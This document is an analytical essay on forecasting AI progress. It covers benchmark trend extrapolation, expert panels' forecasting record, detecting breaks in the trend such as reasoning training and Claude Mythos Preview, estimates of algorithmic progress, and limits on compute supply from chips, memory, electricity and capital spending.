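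AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extended METR's trend to estimate when an AI could do any coding task that a leading company's best engineers can. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that actual progress on METR's 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from that model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph first published, which contained an error.

### Expert panels against simple rules

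The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

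These scores cover questions on energy, weapons and climate as well as AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the result doesn't prove that a formula forecasts AI better than experts do. On the AI questions alone, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened.

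| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, made the same kind of error even though its members could see METR's chart. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Institute asked them to forecast the longest by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

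Simple extrapolation suggests where the panel went wrong. A seven-month doubling time, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, exactly the experts' median. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 5.8 hours, close to the six hours forecast by Todd, who also sits on the panel. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their median implied that the older trend would return.

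Benchmark scores have risen faster than even bold forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. According to Todd, the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026. Todd had set many early forecasts halfway between the pre-2024 trend and the faster one that followed, in case progress slowed again.

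Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey was almost exactly right, but some people answered before OpenAI announced o3's results and some after. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that before 2025 began, o3 had already passed the early group's median forecast for the end of that year.

This record favours extrapolating at the recent rate over both panels and individual judgment, at least for test results about a year ahead. But progress sped up over this period, so a forecaster who learns only to pick the fastest available rate will be badly wrong when progress slows. Extrapolation also has this advantage only where there is a trend. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that forecasters who trusted straight lines on logarithmic charts did well on AI capabilities and much worse on politics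 and culture.

Some technical milestones have no series of scores to extend. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026).

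## Recognising algorithmic breaks in the trend

A break in the trend can be a jump (discontinuity) or a lasting change in the rate of progress (slope change). Sometimes an apparent break is a measurement artefact because only the test has changed.

When a new model scores six months ahead of trend, three different cases can look identical on the day of release. If later models keep that lead, every date in the forecast moves six months earlier. If the rate has also risen from 14 points a year to 21, a milestone 42 points away will take two years instead of three. If the score is an artefact, the forecast should not change.

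### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

The usual measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), a study of past technologies. It gives the size of a jump as the number of years that progress at the past rate would have taken to cover it. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

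The researchers counted any jump of more than ten years, and called those of 100 years or more large. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives, and found 88 jumps, of which only 20 were robust. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and Grace (2020) counts another five that caused robust jumps of between ten and 100 years. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

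About a third of the trends (32%) contained at least one large, robust jump. This is a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they expected to contain jumps. Neither of their two AI cases had one. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't make a jump of that size in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main competition, although that comparison had only two earlier years of data.

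Some jumps also began a period of faster progress. A superconductor discovered in 1987 worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The number of jumps also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. British warships grew in more than a dozen jumps if we assume their earlier growth was linear or exponential, but in none if we assume it was hyperbolic.

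A jump equal to ten years of progress is too high a threshold for AI. At the pace of 2023 and 2024, such a jump would have been about 64 points on the ECI, nearly the whole gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, and Claude Fable 5. Forecasters can keep the method but should measure jumps in months of progress.

### A record 7 points above the last one

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year, and a model is released four months after the last record and scores 7 points above it. At that rate, four months would add 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points. The excess is 2.3 points, or two months of progress.

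Measuring a new model's gain from the last record assumes that the record was on the trend line. If it was 2.3 points below, the new model has only caught up with the trend. As with projections, it is safer to start from the line.

A model two months ahead of trend is also well within the normal scatter. Epoch AI publishes a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model on the ECI, which accounts for errors in the scores and the spread of past records around the trend line. The top of the interval was 5 points above the line in June 2026, and it is 6 points above for early December. A model has to be four or five months ahead of trend before its score alone is good evidence of a break.

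When o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024, it scored 4 points above the line for models without reasoning training. That was nearly eight months of progress at the old rate, but still inside the interval. In December, o1 scored 8.4 points above the line, which put it 16 months ahead and well outside the interval. Epoch AI fitted that line later, using models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have been less sure.

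### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most thorough test so far of whether AI progress has sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, most of them using data from 2023 onward.

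| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| A line with at most one bend | Changes once, if the data favour a bend |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises steadily |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
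| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting later ones. It then added the next model and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also varied which models it included, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

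Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On these three, the two separate lines predicted best. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, then progress two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish an exact growth rate.

Nobody could have drawn the second line of the two-line curve in mid-2024, because no reasoning models had been released. The curve's success is good evidence about what happened in 2024, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have predicted the break.

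A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the faster rate may apply only to skills that developers train for directly. But WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reveal a bend reliably. A forecaster interested in other skills should give some weight to the slower rate until more measures are available.

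### Two sets of growth rates for one index

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. Its September 2026 update gives 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for reasoning models. The two analyses differ more in method than in their findings.

| | Earlier analysis | September 2026 update |
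|---|---|---|
| Models | Records of any kind, December 2021 to December 2025 | Separate records for each kind, March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Lines | Must meet at the break | Need not meet |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year (90% interval 13 to 18) | 14 points a year |
| Break | April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024) | Release of o1-mini, September 2024 |

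The earlier fit cannot represent a jump because its lines must meet. To reach the high scores of late 2024, it had to start climbing months before the first reasoning model came out, and climb more steeply. This is probably why its break falls in April.

The slower rate depends partly on the starting date. In the earlier analysis, the index rose about 22 points in the 15 months between DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) and GPT-4. GPT-4 then led for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while no later model has led for much more than three months. A series that begins with GPT-4 includes this lull but not the rapid rise before it, which makes the first line flatter. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but they suggest that 6 points a year was unusually slow.

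For a forecast from late 2026, the estimate of 14 points a year is better because it uses newer data and allows the lines to diverge. The change in slope has mattered more than the jump. When o1-mini appeared, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. If the old line had continued, the gap would have been about 20 points by September 2026, and more than three-quarters of that gap comes from the difference in slope.

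The newest scores show no sign of a second acceleration. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the trend line in June 2026. By mid-August the line had risen to 164.5 and the record was still 162.5, which was below the line but inside the interval.

### Why reasoning training changed the pace

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model more likely to check its steps or abandon a bad approach. These habits make longer reasoning more effective, so developers could get much higher scores from models they had already pre-trained (trained to predict text). Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimate that this gain is equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute, though each answer requires much more computing.

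One likely reason progress stayed faster after the jump, which the jump itself does not explain, is that reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget. According to notes in Epoch AI's data, it used about 10% as much compute as pre-training for o3, and somewhere between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4, which came out three months later. If pre-training compute grows fourfold in a year, reinforcement learning compute that starts at 10% of it can grow fortyfold before the two are equal. After that, both can only grow as fast as the total budget.

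If this were the whole explanation, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. The ECI kept rising at 14 points a year for almost a year after Grok 4, so either other developers still had room to increase that share or something else also contributed. Longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, as Epoch AI points out, and nobody has separated their effects.

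### Converting better methods into compute

Researchers compare a new method with a larger training run by measuring both in compute. If the new method matches an existing method's performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is three.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

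L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

Here *L* is the error in predicting the next piece of text, *N* is how many adjustable values the model has, and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then represent better methods by multiplying *N* and *D* by factors that grow each year, as if each model were larger and trained on more data than it was. Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. For example, if better methods double effective size every 20 months and effective data every 15, effective compute doubles every 8.6 months.

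One estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with similar gains of 2.5 times a year for image recognition and 3.2 times a year for the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score, after removing the effect of better hardware. Raw prices for a fixed capability have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year. But these declines also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes small models better, so they overstate algorithmic progress.

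Published estimates still vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites annual gains ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold, which would compound to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years.

### How much of the gain depends on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Most of the inventions gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, far less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains, because some of them overlap. When the team added other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes it had not tested, the total for small models was still under 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate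 by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000-fold.

Most of the difference seems to come from one invention whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 77-fold for models of 2017's size. When they extended their results to the size of 2023 models, the gain was 352-fold, so adding compute had increased the benefit of the same invention more than four times.

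Their full account of the gain at 2023 scale has three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and data, worked out in 2022, contributed 3.7.
- Everything whose benefit does not depend on scale contributed 2.6.

The product of these is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The first two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this product and the 22,000 may come from better data or from many small improvements.

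The exact share is uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results to training runs many thousands of times larger. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also shrink the gap. The claim that some gains grow with scale is better supported, because a study of speech models found the same advantage for transformers.

This matters most for forecasts in which compute slows down. By the 2024 estimate, better methods would still multiply effective compute by 2.7 a year if training runs stopped growing. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the gains that don't depend on scale came to only about 9% a year, so progress would depend on another invention like the transformer. Slower growth in compute could also delay its discovery, since an invention that helps a lot at large scale may show little benefit in a small experiment.

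### From compute to index points

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a rule from Epoch AI's work to convert effective compute into ECI points. Multiplying effective compute by a factor *f* adds about 6.5 × ln *f* points, so a doubling adds 4.5 points and a tenfold increase adds 15. In the example of the record 7 points above the last one, the 2.3 points above trend correspond to 43% more effective compute than the trend implied. A somewhat larger training run would be enough to produce this excess.

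The rule is useful for checking whether an explanation is plausible, but it is too rough to predict a score. If reasoning training was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, it should have added 15 points. The gap between Epoch AI's two lines was only 4.7 points in September 2024 and didn't reach 15 until about January 2026. The rule also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which the experiments on transformers contradict.

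### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best recent example of a disputed break. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It looked for acceleration by adapting a method from Ho and colleagues, fitting one line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where Anthropic placed the break.

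The range is wide because the second line is based on very few models. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd interpreted the result as about six months of progress in two months.

A larger training run could explain this. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd suggested that it was about five times larger. Four extra months of progress at 14 points a year is 4.7 points, which by the conversion rule takes only about twice the compute that the trend implied. A company can't make such a large increase every time, so the next models would fall back towards the old trend line.

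Selective comparison may also explain the apparent jump. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, which were behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the line for all developers in February. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161, only 1.5 points above that line. These estimates are converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that much of the apparent jump was one company catching up. Anthropic's set of tests may also contain more programming and agent tasks, on which the model was especially strong.

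Anthropic credits new methods. After interviewing the people involved, it attributes the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from earlier AI models. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge whether other developers could repeat the gain or whether it will grow with scale.

Todd listed results that would help to decide. One was whether the model's 80% time horizon would reach about six hours, as its score on Anthropic's index implied. METR's figure for an early version was 3 hours 6 minutes. Another was whether the next major releases would also be above trend on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, both well inside the interval. If the whole frontier had sped up by even 1.86 times from April, the record ECI score would have been about 170 by mid-August, not 162.5.

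Mythos Preview was probably ahead of Anthropic's trend, but it did not start a faster trend across the field. The most likely explanations are a larger training run and Anthropic catching up with other developers, perhaps with help from a new method.

A broad index like the ECI can still hide a real jump in one skill. Anyone forecasting cybersecurity from the ECI alone would have missed the jump that came with Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview's release. Part of that rise may come from searching old code for the first time, so it doesn't mean the skill itself grew 3.5-fold.

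### Jumps made by the scoring rule

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly with scale.

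Suppose an answer has five digits, and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the fifth power.

| Accuracy on each digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

Accuracy on each digit rises in equal steps, but the score for whole answers is negligible at first and then climbs steeply. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

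A sudden gain can be real even when the underlying skill improves gradually. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 12% to 82%. An employer would see the model go from useless to useful. A forecaster should therefore record partial credit as an early warning and full success as the measure of what people can use. But it is much easier to find a smooth measure after a jump than to know beforehand which one to watch.

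### Signs before, at and after a break

| When | Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A method's advantage grows from small experiments to larger ones | A jump when developers use it at full scale |
| Before | A promising kind of training takes up a small share of the budget | Room for a period of faster progress |
| Before | Partial-credit scores rise while full success stays near zero | A steep rise on the pass-or-fail measure |
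| At | The score is above the prediction interval, not just above the last record | A real departure from trend |
| At | The lead disappears with a different harness, scoring rule or set of benchmarks | An artefact, or a gain in a narrow skill |
| At | The model is much larger or dearer than its predecessor | Extra compute rather than a better method |
| After | The next records return to the old line | An early arrival or a catch-up |
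| After | The next records keep the same lead over the old line | A lasting jump |
| After | Several developers' models move further and further above the old line | A slope change |

The most reliable signs of a break appear after it, and they take time. If the ECI's rate doubled to 28 points a year, the typical record would take about four months to rise 5 points above the old trend line. If the rate rose by half, it would take almost nine months. Confirmation can take longer in practice. The Epoch AI analysis that put a break in April 2024 used data up to December 2025.

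### How large a chance of a break to allow for

A forecaster cannot simply copy a rate from the historical study, because its two measures of how often jumps occur imply very different chances for AI. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which would make the chance in any one year negligible. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. Thirteen reasoning models set records on the ECI in 21 months, or about seven a year, and at 1.4% each the yearly chance would be 10%. The two estimates differ a hundredfold because AI sets records far more often than shipbuilding did. Both refer to jumps equal to a century or more of progress, much larger than anything a forecaster of AI needs to worry about.

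AI's history is short but more relevant. There has been one clear, lasting break in the three and a half years since GPT-4, which implies a chance of about 25% a year. Counting the transformer and reasoning training as the two major breaks since 2012 gives about 13%. A reasonable estimate for a broad index is 15% to 20% a year, or roughly 40% to 50% over three years. These figures rest on one or two events and on a judgement about what counts as a break, so a forecaster could defend 10% or 30% a year.

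Forecasts for a single benchmark should leave more room for sudden jumps than forecasts for broader measures. In the historical study, 13 of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress, compared with only two of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product served its overall purpose.

The allowance for a break should mainly widen the upper end of the forecast. If a break like that of 2024 happened in the middle of 2027, with a jump of 4.7 points and 7.8 extra points a year afterwards, the ECI would be 8.6 points above the old line by the end of that year, or about seven months ahead. A 20% chance of such a break raises the average forecast by only 1.7 points, or about six weeks, but if the break happened, the ECI would be above the top of Epoch AI's present interval. That interval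 assumes that the current line continues, so the forecaster has to add the chance of a break separately. The small improvements that developers make every month are already part of the 14 points a year and need no extra allowance.

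## Compute supply: chips, power, money and sudden expansions

Much of the ECI's rise comes from training runs that use several times as much compute each year. Extending the trend therefore assumes that developers will keep finding enough chips, electricity and money. A forecaster can test this assumption by estimating how much compute will exist at a given date, then how much of it one developer can use to train one model.

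### From the world's chips to one training run

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that would do the same work. It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. By then, chipmakers had delivered about 15 million worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

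OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving customers and research and development (R&D). Experiments take most of the R&D half, so the largest training run might have used 30% of it. That would be 1.74 million × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 261,000 H100-equivalents. Each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that rate, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would use 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

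Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 also gives 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at the end of 2025. The match is partly luck, because the 30% is a guess. But if the guess is roughly right, the largest run used only 15% of OpenAI's chips, and the company could have made the run almost seven times larger without buying more chips.

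### Training compute is growing faster than chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Grok 4's training run is the largest with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train models has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. It attributes this growth to developers using 1.7 times as many chips each year, running them for 1.5 times as long, and buying chips that were 1.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for a third.

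The table sets training compute beside other growth rates from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 6 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | 7.6 months |
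| AI computing power sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months |

Training compute can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever. It has done so until now partly because developers have lengthened their training runs, used less precise arithmetic and taken a larger share of the chips, all of which have limits.

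- **Length.** Once a run would last more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with faster chips and better methods. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch AI gives a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.
- **Precision.** Halving the number of bits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* sees little or no room to go lower.
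- **Share.** OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose their share triples to 75%. If supply grows 2.5 times a year and they want growth of four times, they have to raise their share by a factor of 1.6 each year, and a tripling lasts ln 3 / ln 1.6, or 2.3 years.

Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute will probably slow around early 2028, even if no shortage gets worse.

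### How much training a gigawatt allows

Companies usually announce a data centre's size in gigawatts (GW), so forecasters need to convert power into FLOP. Suppose each accelerator (AI chip) needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

1. One gigawatt divided by 1.4 kilowatts supports about 714,000 accelerators.
2. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, their combined maximum is 7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>.
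3. At 40% use, they do 2.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.
4. In 100 days, they do about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

Real hardware gives somewhat different results. The last column of the table again assumes 40% use for 100 days.

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | FLOP from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, in the 2024 study | 1.7 | 2.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses (1.1 GW) | 1.6 | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
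| The example above | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 (1.9 GW) | 1.1 | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The example is within about 30% of all of them. But it describes a unit of measurement rather than a current chip, which draws about 1,000 watts by itself and does well over 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so a gigawatt planned for 2029 would provide correspondingly more computation. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double every figure in the last column, because an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

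### Packaging and memory

To finish an AI chip, manufacturers join a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

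Memory has become the tighter limit. A Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Some of SK Hynix's new plants won't be ready until 2028 or 2029, according to IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026), so money that customers commit now may buy little extra memory before then.

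The shortage also shows in prices. The cost of renting a chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

Even so, supply is growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Once memory is plentiful, AI chip production could rise sharply, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for processors.

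### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that this will reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

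These totals include ordinary internet services. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% growth a year. If chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.4, or about 1.75, each year.

Capacity figures allow somewhat faster growth. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 120 GW of new data centres by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI. The 15 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 needed about 21 GW, at 1.4 kilowatts each. If 90 GW is added for AI over five years, power grows 40% a year and compute roughly doubles each year. Both results are below today's growth of 2.5 times a year, so the IEA's outlook implies a slowdown before 2030.

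Delivering electricity takes longer than building the data centre that uses it. According to O'Sullivan, a data centre takes two or three years to build and a high-voltage line or substation roughly twice as long. In several large markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system now supplies at its peak. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that gas turbines and transformers have become harder to get. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Many of these are wind, solar and battery projects, so the queue is a better measure of delay than of demand from AI.

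### Can developers pay to get round the grid?

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion. The 2024 study estimates that a gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. A plant large enough for New Carlisle's 1.1 GW would therefore cost between $1 billion and $2.8 billion, at most 8% of the site's cost.

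Todd puts the rent for an H100 at about $2 an hour. At that price, each month of delay in bringing New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents into use would cost about $1 billion. A developer would therefore break even on the cheaper power plant if it got the site running one month sooner.

Developers can also get power by spreading a training run over several data centres, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra, and could choose sites on different grids. They can also agree to use less when the grid is short of power. The IEA estimates that such flexible connections, together with better grid technology, could let up to 1,600 GW of the waiting projects connect in the near term.

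The evidence so far favours the view that developers can overcome power shortages by spending more. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt sites in two years or less. But until factories make more turbines and transformers, a company that pays extra for this equipment usually takes it from another buyer. Power is therefore more likely to slow the growth of the world's total AI compute than to stop the richest developers from enlarging their biggest runs, at least until 2028. Local opposition could make power a constraint on those runs sooner.

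### Capital spending and cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (2026).

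That is a 1.8-fold increase. The computing power a dollar buys about doubles every 2.5 years, which means it grows 1.32 times a year. Multiplying the two shows new computing power growing 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.5 times that Epoch AI measured from chip sales.

By the same arithmetic, keeping up this pace would require spending to grow by a factor of almost 1.9 each year, to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $2.6 trillion in 2028. The power needed for each dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly constant, so the new data centres of 2028 would need about 3.6 times as much power as those of 2026.

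These companies have so far paid for most of the expansion from their profits, but their spending is catching up with the cash they bring in. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web's "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta already spend more than they take in.

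They can still borrow, and developers can rent. After studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. By its figures, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. This is good evidence about financing in 2027, because companies have already signed many of that year's contracts, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when lenders would have to believe that AI revenue will keep multiplying. If capital spending grew by only 30% a year, new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year.

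### Epoch AI's 2024 study, two years on

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030. For each constraint, it projected the total supply, estimated the share that one developer could get, and calculated the largest training run that share would allow.

| Constraint | Projected for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
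| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
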